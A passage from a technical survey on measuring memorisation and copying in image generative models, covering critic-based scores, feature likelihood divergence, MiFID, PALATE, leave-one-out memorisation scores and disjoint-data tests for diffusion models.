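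Patchwork copying is harder to catch. If a generator joins the left half of one training image to the right half of another, the result is far from both, and about equally far, so the one-third rule does not flag it. An evaluator can look for this by running the tests on parts of images. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* tested a GAN trained on faces this way, by searching for inputs that reproduced only the eyes or only the mouth of a real photograph. The errors on training and held-out faces did not differ significantly at the paper's 1% threshold, though the eyes (p = 0.055) came much closer to it than the mouths (p = 0.69). A check like this covers only the parts the evaluator thinks to test.

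## Scores that combine sample quality and copying

A generator with unrealistic samples passes most tests for copying, and a generator that copies gets a good FID. Using both gives two results, which can rank models differently. Benchmarks and competitions need one ranking, so several research groups have designed scores that get worse when samples are poor, leave out part of the data, or repeat the training set. Lower is better for all of these scores.

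### Training a critic

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, studied a type of score called a *neural network divergence*. The evaluator trains a new network, the *critic*, to tell the generator's samples from real examples that the generator never trained on. The better the critic becomes at this, the worse the generator's score. In its simplest form, the score is

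$$D(p^*,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim p^*}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[f(x)]\Big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution, $q$ is the generator's, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that the critic's architecture can represent. Training searches this set for the function whose average output differs most between real and generated examples. The critic can easily tell generated samples from real ones if they are unrealistic or leave out some kinds of data. Copies are real examples, so the critic can recognise them only by memorising them, which works if there are few enough.

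Whether a generator can score well by copying depends on how many samples it takes to estimate the score. Suppose an evaluator can always estimate a score to within $\varepsilon$ from $m$ samples. Suppose also that we have a good generator and a second one that only picks at random from a list of $m^2$ samples drawn from the first. A batch of $m$ draws from the list has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from $m$ fresh samples from the good generator. The estimate has to be accurate for both generators, so their true scores differ by less than $2\varepsilon$.

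A model that only copies its training set is hard to tell from a perfect generator until the number of samples reaches roughly the square root of the training set's size. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is about 224 samples. Any score that stabilises by then rates a copier almost as highly as a perfect generator, and a real model has little chance of beating the copier. Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that a score must need a large sample from the model to prevent copiers from scoring best. This is practical, because a typical GAN can produce 50 million images in a reasonable time. But a score must not need more samples than anyone can draw. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance, for example, converge so slowly in high dimensions that they systematically favour blurry images.

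A larger critic can memorise more copies, but it also needs more held-out data, because it can memorise that data too. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) worked out this trade-off for critics that give yes-or-no answers. The richness of a set of critics is measured by its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of examples that the critics can label in every possible way. If $d$ is finite, the number of held-out examples needed to estimate the score to within $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$. If $d$ is infinite, no amount of held-out data guarantees that an evaluator will pick the better of two models. The best possible guarantee is that the chosen model's true score is at most about three times the other's.

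### What the critic scores showed

Gulrajani and colleagues built a convolutional critic for 32 by 32 pixel images and trained it on 25 million inputs. They required a useful model to score better than one that copies the training set, and tested whether a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 could do so.

| Score | GAN | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Critic, against training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
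| Critic, against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

FID put the copier far ahead of the GAN even on test images, while the critic put the GAN ahead. The held-out images matter a great deal to the critic's result, because the copier's critic score is almost perfect when measured against the training images.

In another experiment, they trained a GAN on small ImageNet images and asked how many training images a copier would have to memorise to beat it. Under FID, 1,024 were enough. With a small critic the number was 32,768, and with the full critic, which had four times as many channels in each layer, it was over a million. A larger critic therefore makes the score weigh variety more heavily.

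A held-out set of normal size biases the critic's score, since a critic large enough to memorise copies can also memorise 10,000 test images. To check how much this matters, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs and scored each one against 10,000 test images and against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that the bias rarely changes the models' ranking, at least among GANs.

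The results are less reassuring across different kinds of models. On CIFAR-10, the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ scored 16.17 and a VAE scored 18.11, both worse than the copier's 14.62, although nothing suggests that either model copies. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that the GAN had an advantage because it had trained against a network much like the critic. An evaluator can't tell from a single critic score whether a model scored poorly because of its realism, its coverage or its copying, or only because it was trained differently.

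The circle makes the trade-offs easier to see. A critic measures the Wasserstein distance if its only limit is that its output may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The critic in these experiments used a training objective that approximates this. The last column gives the number of evenly spaced real points that would get the same score.

| Generator | Ideal critic's score | Equivalent number of real points |
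|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | 0 | unlimited |
| Copier | 2.5 | 10 |
| Near-copier | 2.25 | about 11 |
| Half-coverage sampler | 12.5 | 2 |
| Noise generator | 20 | about 1 |

The half-coverage sampler produces only new, realistic points but scores five times worse than the copier. An otherwise perfect sampler that misses one stretch of the circle beats the copier only if that stretch is shorter than a tenth of the circle. Beating the copier gets harder as the training set grows, and with a thousand training points the missing stretch would have to be shorter than a thousandth of the circle.

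The last column follows an idea in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), which defines a generator's equivalent sample size as the number of true draws whose statistical error matches the generator's. The paper uses random draws, whereas the circle's points are evenly spaced. This number is easier to interpret than a raw distance, and comparing it with the size of the training set shows whether the generator does better than copying. But it is still a single number, and the near-copier narrowly passes with about 11.

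### Copies with noise added

The near-copier's advantage over the copier can be much larger with a real critic. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) built a generator that picks an image from a random subset of the MNIST digits and adds random noise to its pixels. They varied the subset from 1,000 to 60,000 images and the noise from none to a level at which the digits were still recognisable. The generator produced new samples throughout the critic's training, as Gulrajani and colleagues recommended.

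Adding noise improved the score, even though noise makes the images worse and should therefore worsen the score. At the highest noise level, a generator that had memorised 1,000 images scored much better than the full set of 60,000 clean training images. The critic also gave noisy copies of 10,000 images the same score as noisy copies of 60,000. Because the noise was always new, no sample appeared twice, and the critic could no longer detect copies by memorising them.

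Thanh-Tung and Tran propose training the critic only on a fixed set of generated samples. With a fixed set of 60,000 noisy digits, more noise gave a worse score, as it should. They also trained GANs on random subsets of the digits and scored each one with a fixed set and with fresh samples. The fixed sets gave only slightly worse scores, which suggests that GAN outputs are much less noisy than the artificial digits. The score's vulnerability to added noise therefore matters most in a contest, where someone might add noise on purpose.

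The fix limits the sample size, which Gulrajani and colleagues wanted to increase. A copier of 60,000 images that produces 60,000 samples will output about 38,000 different images. In the experiment without noise, the score hardly changed as the number of memorised images approached 60,000. A critic of this size would probably be poor at telling such a copier from a perfect generator.

Their other proposal adds a penalty for complexity. It is based on the *minimum description length* principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of itself and the data together. The proposal applies to generators such as GANs and VAEs, which turn a random input directly into an output:

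$$\text{score}=\alpha\,f(T,G)+\mathbb E\big[s_{\max}\big]$$

Here $f(T,G)$ is a divergence between the training set and the generated samples, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. To compute $s_{\max}$, the evaluator picks two random inputs, moves from one to the other at constant speed, and records the fastest rate at which the output changes.

Suppose a generator's output goes round the circle once as its input increases from 0 to 1. The fair sampler's output moves at a steady speed of 100. A generator that imitates the near-copier has to keep almost all its outputs inside the ten short stretches and cross the 90 units between them with the remaining inputs. If 1% of inputs fall in the crossings, the output moves at 9,000 there. Both outputs travel the same total distance, so only the maximum speed reveals the memorisation. In the experiments on MNIST, the maximum speed separated several types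 of GAN that had almost the same average path length.

The penalty alone would favour a generator with little variety, such as the half-coverage sampler, whose speed is only 50. The ranking therefore depends on $\alpha$, and Thanh-Tung and Tran had neither tested its effect in practice nor found a way to choose it.

### The feature likelihood divergence

Held-out likelihood already combines coverage and copying to some extent, but many generators cannot supply it. Jiralerspong and colleagues estimate a likelihood from samples instead. Their method resembles a Parzen window, except that each Gaussian has its own width and the evaluator fits the widths to the training set. The steps are:

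1. Pass the training images, the held-out images and the generated images through a feature network, usually DINOv2.
2. Centre a Gaussian on the feature vector $g_j$ of each of the $m$ generated images. The density at a point $x$ is the average

$$p(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal N\big(x;\,g_j,\,\sigma_j^2 I\big)$$

3. Find the widths $\sigma_j$ that give the training images the highest average log-likelihood.
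4. Compute the average log-likelihood of the held-out images under the resulting density, and convert it to a score:

$$\mathrm{FLD}=-\frac{100}{d}\,\overline{\log p(x_{\text{held-out}})}-C$$

Here $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, and the constant $C$ is chosen so that a perfect generator scores 0. To estimate $C$, the evaluator splits the training set in two, treats one half as the samples of a perfect generator and fits the widths to the other half. $C$ is the same for every model on a given dataset, so it does not affect their ranking.

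Copies score badly because of step 3. A Gaussian gives the highest density to a point at distance $\delta$ when its width is $\delta/\sqrt d$. A sample very close to a training image therefore gets a very narrow Gaussian, which gives that training image very high density and other images almost none.

On the circle $d$ is 1, so a sample 0.25 from its nearest training point gets a width of about 0.25. A fresh point 2.5 from the sample is then ten widths away, which lowers its log-likelihood by $10^2/2=50$ nats. If the sample had been 2.5 from its nearest training point, its width would have been about 2.5, and the reduction for the same fresh point would have been only half a nat.

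The near-copier as a whole does somewhat better than this, because its samples that lie nearly 0.5 from a training point have wider Gaussians. With many samples, the log-likelihood of a fresh point 2.5 from the nearest training point is about −14, compared with −4.6 under the true distribution. The copier's widths are all zero, so its log-likelihood at any fresh point is minus infinity.

These figures leave out a small *base likelihood* that the method gives each training image during the fit. If most samples are copies, some training images may have no sample near them, and the fit might widen the copies' Gaussians to reach those images. With the base likelihood, widening the Gaussians improves the fit much less.

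### How much copying changes the score

The score penalises a generator heavily if it always copies, but only lightly if it copies some of the time. If a share $c$ of the samples are exact copies, the others still form a reasonable density, and the average in step 2 only shrinks it by a factor of $1-c$. This lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$ nats per held-out image, which is 0.69 nats when half the samples are copies and 4.61 when 99% are. This is the same mixture argument that Theis and colleagues made. With 1,024 feature dimensions, as in a common version of DINOv2, multiplying by $100/d$ turns these penalties into 0.07 and 0.45 points. The remaining samples also cover the data less densely, which increases the penalty. For comparison, two strong CIFAR-10 models, PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, scored 4.58 and 5.58.

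Dziarmaga and colleagues observed this pattern when they mixed increasing proportions of training images into the samples of models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The feature likelihood divergence stayed almost flat for most of the range, then rose sharply as the proportion neared 100%. At 100% it became numerically unstable and reached around ten million. They were promoting a rival score, but the same result follows from the arithmetic.

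Jiralerspong and colleagues tested for copying mainly with a second quantity, the difference between the score against the training set and the score against the held-out set. A negative difference means the samples fit the training images better than unseen ones. The difference is much more sensitive to copying than the score itself, because even a few narrow Gaussians make their training images far more likely.

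They computed the difference in the experiment where altered training images gradually replaced samples from a strong CIFAR-10 model, PFGM++. The samples had gone through the same alteration, such as a blur or a change of colours, so realism and variety stayed roughly constant while copying increased. The difference detected copying under every transformation, though less clearly under large ones. The three-sample test of Meehan and colleagues missed the most heavily altered copies, and authenticity did not flag any of the sets as copied.

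Jiralerspong and colleagues tested how the score weighs fidelity, diversity and novelty by blurring samples, replacing some with duplicates of other samples, or replacing some with training images, and they combined these changes two at a time. Fidelity had the largest effect, then diversity, then novelty, except that the score became very high when every sample was a copy of a training image. They consider this the right order because unrealistic samples are useless, whereas a user can remove duplicates, and a model that sometimes copies can still be useful if it also makes new images. That reasoning suits someone who wants pictures, but a hospital releasing synthetic patient records would want the opposite order, since a generator that copies one record in ten could expose thousands of people while its score barely changed.

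In the published rankings, the models with the best scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also showed the strongest signs of overfitting, but a reader who saw only the scores would not know this. Among the models tested on CIFAR-10, PFGM++ had the best score and the most negative difference, −0.35. On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had both, though other tests of this model contradict each other. Some of the ImageNet gap may come from differences between ImageNet's training and validation images.

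The zero point, which represents a perfect model, is also not fully reliable. When Jiralerspong and colleagues used Inception features instead of DINOv2, several ImageNet models scored below 0. They suspect this happened because Inception was trained on ImageNet, so its features for the training images differ from its features for other images.

Unlike most single scores, the fitted widths can be used to find individual samples that are likely copies. Sorting samples by the highest likelihood that each one's Gaussian gives to any training image puts the most likely copies first. On CIFAR-10, this turned up near-copies from every model tested, including repeated copies of one car that appears several times in the training set. An evaluator who reports the score should also inspect this list.

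### Penalising FID for copying

Another approach keeps FID and multiplies it by a penalty. Bai and colleagues did this for their dog-image contest, where entrants made over 11,000 submissions. For each generated image, their *memorisation-informed FID* finds the cosine similarity to the closest training image in feature space and subtracts it from 1. The average of these values is the memorisation distance $s$. The score is

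$$\mathrm{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FID} & \text{if } s<\tau\\[2mm] \mathrm{FID} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $s$ is 0.1 and the threshold $\tau$ is higher than that, the score is ten times the FID. Above the threshold, copying has no effect. The organisers set the threshold after entries closed, using submissions that they had roughly labelled as legitimate or not. They also chose the feature network for the final ranking, NASNet, because it separated those two groups best. Entrants could appeal against a penalty, and the organisers read code to catch copies that had escaped one. The penalty cut the time this took by a factor of about five.

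Some entrants tried to narrowly avoid the penalty. One method passed the training images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to produce slightly altered copies. Another cropped, blended or added noise to the training images, but the results were generally penalised. Since $s$ is an average over all samples, a model that copied only a small share of its images would also have avoided the penalty.

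Multiplying FID by a penalty also fails to penalise a model that copies the whole training set. Its FID against that set is exactly 0, so its score is 0 whatever the penalty. On the circle, the copier and the near-copier would both get perfect scores. This extreme case did not arise in the contest, because each entry had only 10,000 images and the final ranking used additional dog pictures as a reference.

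Among the 500 legitimate models, FID and the memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, so models with better FID produced images closer to the training set. Bai and colleagues interpret this as widespread unintentional memorisation. Another possible explanation is that better models produce more realistic dogs, which lie closer to all real dogs, including those in the training set. The researchers argue that this should not produce such a strong correlation among the top 100 entries, whose images people could barely tell apart in quality. The study does not report how close new dog photographs lie to the training set, which would have helped to settle the question.

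The contest rankings also depended heavily on the feature space. Among the 500 legitimate models, switching from Inception to NASNet features moved an entry by 95 places on average, and only one entry was in the top five on both lists. Bai and colleagues describe the penalised score as a way to screen contest entries and do not recommend it as a general replacement for FID.

### PALATE

Dziarmaga and colleagues add the two parts instead of multiplying them. Their distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the average similarity of pairs within each of two sets with the average similarity of pairs drawn across them. Write $D(G,H)$ for the squared distance from the generated samples to the held-out set and $D(G,T)$ for the squared distance to the training set. The copying term is

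$$\mathrm{PALATE}=\frac{D(G,H)}{D(G,H)+D(G,T)}$$

It is 1 for a model that reproduces the training set exactly and about 1/2 for a model that is equally far from both sets. The combined score, $M_{\text{PALATE}}$, is the average of this copying term and a version of $D(G,H)$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A filter leaves unrealistic samples out of the copying term, so they affect only the $D(G,H)$ term.

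As more training images replaced generated ones, the combined score rose smoothly, whereas the feature likelihood divergence stayed flat. The combined score also takes less time and memory to compute than the divergence on large sample sets. Among real models, however, the copying term hardly varies, ranging only from 0.4999 to 0.5018 across the 24 that Dziarmaga and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because the formula gives its two terms equal weight, that variation changes the combined score by less than 0.001, while the combined score itself ranged from 0.26 to 0.39. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the other term, which measures fidelity and coverage.

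As with FID, the triangle inequality means that the distances from the samples to the two real sets can differ only slightly, so the ratio stays close to 1/2 unless a model is almost perfect or copies heavily. The tiny differences still carry some information. Across the CIFAR-10 models, the copying term had a rank correlation of 0.65 with a separate measure of memorisation, about the same as the 0.63 for the difference used by Jiralerspong and colleagues. Averaging the copying term with one that varies far more from model to model hides most of that information, so an evaluator should report the copying term separately, with more decimal places than usual.

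### Keeping the scores apart

*CADMA* (2026) makes a similar complaint about FID: when one model scores better than another, you can't tell from the scores whether fidelity, diversity or both made the difference. The two properties can be measured separately, but *Position* (2025) checked current measures of fidelity and diversity against simple cases where the right answer is clear, and every measure failed many of the checks.

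Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, use four separate scores based on a practical task, such as classifying images. *Quality* compares a classifier trained only on generated data with one trained on real data. *Utility* measures how much adding generated data to real training data improves a classifier, relative to adding the same amount of new real data. *Indistinguishability* measures how poorly another classifier tells generated data from real data, and *similarity* measures how thoroughly generated and real data mix among each other's nearest neighbours.

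When Simionescu and Costa replaced more and more samples with training examples, similarity rose, because copies lie among the real data. But the gain from adding the samples to the training data fell, because a classifier learns little from examples it already has. An average of the two scores could have stayed the same while copying increased.

To rank generators without averaging the four scores, they set a minimum for each score, allowing for uncertainty, and group the generators by how many minimums they miss. Within a group, one generator beats another only if it is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. They repeat this comparison many times with random variation in the scores. The minimums are still a judgement about what matters, but anyone can see and change them.

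The method needs labelled data and a task that resembles the intended use. Calculating utility also requires a second set of real data that the generator has not trained on, and those data must improve the classifier by more than 0.001. Otherwise, utility is undefined and the generator gets no rank. The uncertainty allowances in the experiments are approximations, not formal confidence bounds.

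## Retraining the model on different parts of the data

The tests so far compare one trained model's output with real data. An evaluator who can retrain the model can measure more directly how much it depends on particular examples, by changing the training examples and measuring how the model changes. *Leave-one-out memorisation* is the fall in an example's log-likelihood when the model is trained without it. In the *disjoint-data test*, the evaluator trains two models on non-overlapping data and checks whether they produce the same samples from the same random noise. Neither test requires permanently held-out data, because the data used to train one model are unseen data for another.

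### The score for a single example

Van den Burg and Williams define the leave-one-out score in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*. For a training example $x_i$ in a training set $D$, it is

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

Here $P(x\mid D)$ is the density the model gives to $x$ after training on $D$, averaged over several training runs because each run starts from different random settings. A score of 0 means that training on the example does not change its density. A score of 10 means that training on the example multiplies its density by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

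On the circle, mixing 1% of the fair sampler into the near-copier keeps every density above zero. The near-copier's density at position 0 is then 0.0991 after training on all ten points and 0.0001 after training without the point there, so the score is ln 991, or 6.9. The fair sampler scores 0 everywhere. The half-coverage sampler, with the same 1% mixed in, also scores 0, provided that the half it covers doesn't depend on the missing point. The score therefore detects memorisation but not poor coverage. Unlike the tests for copies, it needs no feature space or samples, but it needs a model whose likelihood can be computed.

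### Ten folds instead of 60,000 runs

Following the definition literally would mean retraining the model once for every example, which is 60,000 times for MNIST, and then repeating all of that to average out the randomness. Van den Burg and Williams use cross-validation instead:

1. Divide the training set at random into $K$ equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on all the other folds. Record the log-likelihood that it gives to every example, including those in the missing fold.
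3. Repeat the first two steps $L$ times with new random divisions.
4. For each example, average the likelihoods from the $L(K-1)$ models that trained on it, average the likelihoods from the $L$ models that did not, and subtract the logarithms:

$$\hat M_i=\log\Big[\frac{1}{L(K-1)}\sum_{\text{trained on }x_i}p(x_i)\Big]-\log\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{not trained on }x_i}p(x_i)\Big]$$

With $K=L=10$, this takes 100 training runs regardless of the training set's size. The main experiments, on small VAEs and 32 by 32 pixel images, took about 200 hours on one consumer graphics card.

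The estimate tends to be too high, for two reasons. First, leaving out a tenth of the data removes some of an example's neighbours as well as the example. Second, an average of likelihoods depends almost entirely on the run with the highest likelihood, and the highest of 90 is usually greater than the highest of 10. If an example's log-likelihood were normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 20 nats, it would score about 16 on average without any memorisation. Averaging the log-likelihoods instead would remove this second bias.

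Duplicates cause the opposite error. If an image has a duplicate in the training set, the duplicate usually stays in when the image is left out, so the score is close to 0 even if the model copies both constantly. Van den Burg and Williams recognised several CIFAR-10 cars among the published samples of two diffusion models. These cars appear in the training set several times in slightly different versions, so a leave-one-out score would probably miss them. Evaluators can avoid this by removing duplicates first or by keeping each group of duplicates in one fold.

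### Memorised images that look ordinary

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The table gives approximate scores in nats.

| Training set | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, learning rate 0.001 | −18 | 4.4 | 210 |
| MNIST, learning rate 0.0001 | −13 | 3.5 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | −180 | 97 | 900 |
| CelebA | −450 | 60 | 6,500 |

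Scores are comparable between models trained on the same data but not between datasets, because the likelihoods are on different scales. Even within one dataset, the range of scores can differ between classes of object.

Some of the images with the highest scores looked odd, but others looked much like the images with low scores. Among the 5% of CelebA images with the highest scores, more than half had a log-likelihood within the middle 90% for all the images. Deleting the images to which the trained model assigns a low likelihood would therefore leave most of the memorised ones in place.

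On MNIST, the model memorised training data even when there was no gap between training loss and test loss, although people often take the lack of a gap as evidence that a model has not memorised anything. At the lower learning rate, where no gap appeared, one digit had a log-likelihood of −178 when the model trained without it and −97 when it trained with it. The higher value is about average for that kind of digit, so the example went from an extreme outlier to a typical case. At the higher learning rate a gap did open, but the highest memorisation scores were already large before it appeared, so early stopping would have reduced memorisation without removing it.

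The scores were almost unrelated to the results of the same study's nearest-neighbour comparison, described in the section on copies. This is partly because the comparison is noisy, as it depends on which samples the model happens to produce. The two also measure different things, since a memorised image may have a sharp peak in density around it that contains too little probability for the image to appear in a few thousand samples.

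There is no agreed threshold for a worrying score, but *differential privacy* gives one point of reference. A training method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one example never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. No example can then have a true score above $\varepsilon$, so a reliable score of 80 would rule out $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$ below 80. But a low maximum score does not show that the method is differentially private, because the definition covers every possible dataset and the evaluator has tested only one.

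### Why one model can both memorise and generalise

Overfitting usually describes a whole model, but a leave-one-out score is local. Suppose the real data on the circle were bunched together, so that nine of the ten training points lay at 0, 1, 2, ..., 8 and the tenth at 50. A generator picks a training point and shifts it by up to 5 in either direction, except that 1% of its samples again come from a fair sampler.

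Removing the point at 4 lowers the density there only from 0.0892 to 0.0881, a score of 0.01, because its eight neighbours still contribute density there. Removing the point at 50 lowers the density there from 0.0100 to 0.0001, a score of 4.6. The same generator pools information from nine examples near 4, but near 50 nearly everything it produces is an altered version of one example.

A neural network does not use a fixed shift like this, but it has the same difficulty. It has to put some probability in regions that contain only one or two training examples, with little else there to generalise from. For privacy, the highest scores therefore matter more than the median, because the person with the isolated record is the one at risk. An average over the whole training set would hide this risk.

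### Leaving examples out of a diffusion model

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, extended the score to diffusion models. Their definition averages log-likelihoods, which avoids the bias towards the best run. Because these likelihoods take a lot of computation during training, they tracked the denoising loss instead and measured how much lower the loss was on an image when the model had trained on that image.

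They considered retraining once per image too computationally demanding, so they removed the ten most memorised images together from training sets of 128 and 1,024 ImageNet pictures and retrained once for each set. The difference in loss on those images between the models trained with and without them grew quickly early in training, levelled off, and grew again as the share of generated samples that were copies approached 100%. The result shows that the effect of a single image on the loss is measurable, but not how common memorisation is, because the ten images were chosen for having been memorised.

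The same study shows that a falling validation loss does not rule out copying. For every training set from 128 to 4,096 images, the validation loss kept falling throughout training, yet the share of copies reached 100% for all but the largest set. In other experiments the validation loss started rising around the time that copying began, and it isn't clear why it did not do so here.

Sule and colleagues propose a signal that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. It is the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the input image changes. In their experiments on faces, the average curvature on validation images diverged from that on training images at about the point where copying began to accelerate. Curvature may therefore help detect when a model as a whole is starting to copy more, but it can't replace the leave-one-out score, because an image's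 own curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

### Two models, separate data, the same noise

A diffusion model with a fixed sampling procedure turns each pattern of starting noise into one image. If the model has learned the distribution, this image should depend on the noise and the distribution but not on which examples happened to be in the training set. The disjoint-data test checks this:

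1. Remove near-duplicates from the data and split the rest into two sets with no images in common.
2. Train the same kind of model on each set.
3. Generate images from both models with the same starting noise. If the sampler adds more noise along the way, use the same random numbers at every step.
4. Measure how far apart the paired images are, and how far each image is from its nearest training example.

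Suppose two models of each kind on the circle are trained, one on the points 0, 10, ..., 90 and the other on 5, 15, ..., 95. Given the same random input, both copiers pick the same position on the circle and output their nearest training point. That position always lies between a point of one set and a neighbouring point of the other, so their outputs are always 5 apart. The table assumes that the half-coverage samplers miss the same half and that the noise generators output the same point.

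| Generator | Distance between paired samples | Average distance to own nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | 0 | 2.5 |
| Copier | 5 | 0 |
| Near-copier | 5 | 0.25 |
| Half-coverage sampler | 0 | 2.5 |
| Noise generator | 0 | 20 |

Two random points on the circle are 25 apart on average, so a distance of 5 on its own could look like fairly good agreement. Comparing the columns is more informative, because the copiers' outputs are closer to their own training data than to each other, while the reverse is true of the fair samplers' outputs.

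The models also need separate training data. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that seven diffusion models produced similar images from the same noise, although they differed in training loss, sampler or the way noise was added. But all seven had trained on CIFAR-10, and models that copy the same training set can also agree.

### Why the noise has to match

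The test doesn't work directly for every kind of generator. Suppose that one fair sampler turns a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 into the position $100u$ on the circle, and another turns it into $100u+37$, with positions past 100 wrapping back to 0. Both are perfect, but their outputs for the same $u$ are always 37 apart. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that GANs and VAEs can differ in the same way, because rotating the space of random inputs leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged but changes which input gives which output. Two good GANs can therefore disagree on every pair. It may be possible to align their inputs first, but Wang and colleagues leave this to future work.

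Diffusion models do not have the same freedom, because the distribution alone determines which way an ideal model should move each noisy image. Autoregressive models make a long chain of random choices, so they have no single starting noise to match.

### How much data it takes for the models to agree

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran the test on CelebA faces at 80 by 80 pixels. They first removed images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to another image. They then trained pairs of denoising networks, each with 7.6 million parameters, on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 faces.

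With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own training examples almost exactly, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but had some distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and the faces no longer resembled images in either training set. At this size, the denoising error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level.

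Matching average errors alone would be weaker evidence, since two networks can have the same average error and still make different errors on each image. The agreement shows that the networks had learned nearly the same function, though in one case their samples followed the same path for about half of the sampling process and then diverged towards different faces.

Results were similar for photographs of bedrooms and for a different, smaller network. On 32 by 32 pixel bedrooms, 20,000 images per network were enough. The number required depends on the image size, the data and the network, so it can't be assumed to apply to other models.

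In the bedroom experiments, a network trained on 100 images also copied by joining patches from different training images. The one-third rule misses this kind of copying, but the disjoint-data test can catch it, because a network trained on other bedrooms has different patches to copy.

### The models agree most before the test loss is lowest

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared models at the end of training. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, followed two models through training, each on its own set of 2,048 faces. The models produced nearly identical images until memorisation began, which the paper defines as the point where training and validation loss separate. After that, the paired images grew steadily less alike, and each model's images grew more like its own training set. Favero and colleagues conclude that stopping training early can prevent memorisation,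 even in very large models.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues, whose drifting faces came up in the section on likelihood, trained 15 diffusion models, each on a different set of 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels. At regular checkpoints during 5,000 passes through the data, every model generated 512 images from the same set of noise samples. For each of the 105 pairs of models, they averaged the cosine similarity between images generated from the same noise sample.

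The models' images became more alike and then less alike. They were most alike after about 620 passes, when nearly all the matching pairs inspected were almost identical. The test loss kept falling until about 1,333 passes, so the models were still getting better at denoising new faces while their samples moved apart. When the test loss was lowest, some of the matching pairs were visibly different. Both pass counts are averages, and the curves for individual pairs varied considerably.

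Two models could drift apart because of randomness in training rather than differences in their data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues checked this by giving two models the same noisy version of a real face and comparing the noise each predicted. Until about the peak of agreement between the models, it made no difference whether the face came from one model's training set or from neither. After that, the amount of disagreement differed between the two cases, and the difference was clear at the lowest test loss. The models' disagreement therefore depended on the particular images they had trained on.

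Almost none of these samples counted as copies under the one-third rule. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), whose experimental set-up Garnier-Brun and colleagues followed, found that copies appear some time after the model starts to overfit. So on these faces, agreement between models falls first, then the test loss starts to rise, and copies appear last.

Whether stopping at the lowest test loss is good enough depends on the use. For a generator of stock pictures, some drift towards the training data may be acceptable in exchange for greater accuracy. For medical records, stopping nearer the peak of agreement is safer, although the model will not yet have learned all it could about the distribution.

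### Why the samples drift while the loss improves

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the drift to the order in which networks learn. A network learns coarse structure first, and a thousand faces are enough to learn it well, so two models trained on different faces end up with the same version of it. Fine detail comes later and needs more data than the training set contains, so the network approximates it from its own training examples. This is better than no detail, so the test loss still falls, but the approximation differs from one training set to another.

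They tested this explanation on artificial sequences of 16 symbols, built by rules that expand each symbol into two, four times over. The rules near the top relate distant symbols. For such data, one can calculate the best possible denoiser, and coarser ones that ignore the top levels. Networks trained on 12,000 sequences approached these denoisers in turn, from the coarsest to the more detailed, and came closest to the one that lacked only the top level. They then continued to approach the best denoiser, but models trained on different sequences became less alike. With 5,000 sequences, the networks stopped one level lower and the biased phase lasted longer. With 70,000, the bias was negligible.

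The loss on an example is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far the model's guess is from the best possible guess given the noisy input, and the second measures how far the guess leans towards the particular clean example behind the noise. The second part averages to zero on new data for any model, but not on the training data, where training can lower the loss by increasing the lean. A test set therefore does not reveal the drift. A model can get closer to the best guess while leaning more towards its training examples, and only the improvement shows up in the test loss.

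Models other than neural networks also have this problem. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a generator that outputs training sequences with random errors at an adjustable rate. At the rate with the lowest test loss, the outputs were already closer to the training set than fresh sequences would be. In the section on copies, the three-sample test of Meehan and colleagues gave a slightly negative score to the Gaussian generator with the best held-out likelihood. That looked like a false alarm, but the generator may also have been too close to its training data.

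All the face experiments used small images, moderately sized networks and only 1,024 examples per model. Results on artificial data suggest that more examples would shrink the bias. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on a large commercial model, whose training set is far bigger but contains many rare subjects with few examples each.

### Models that agree and are both wrong

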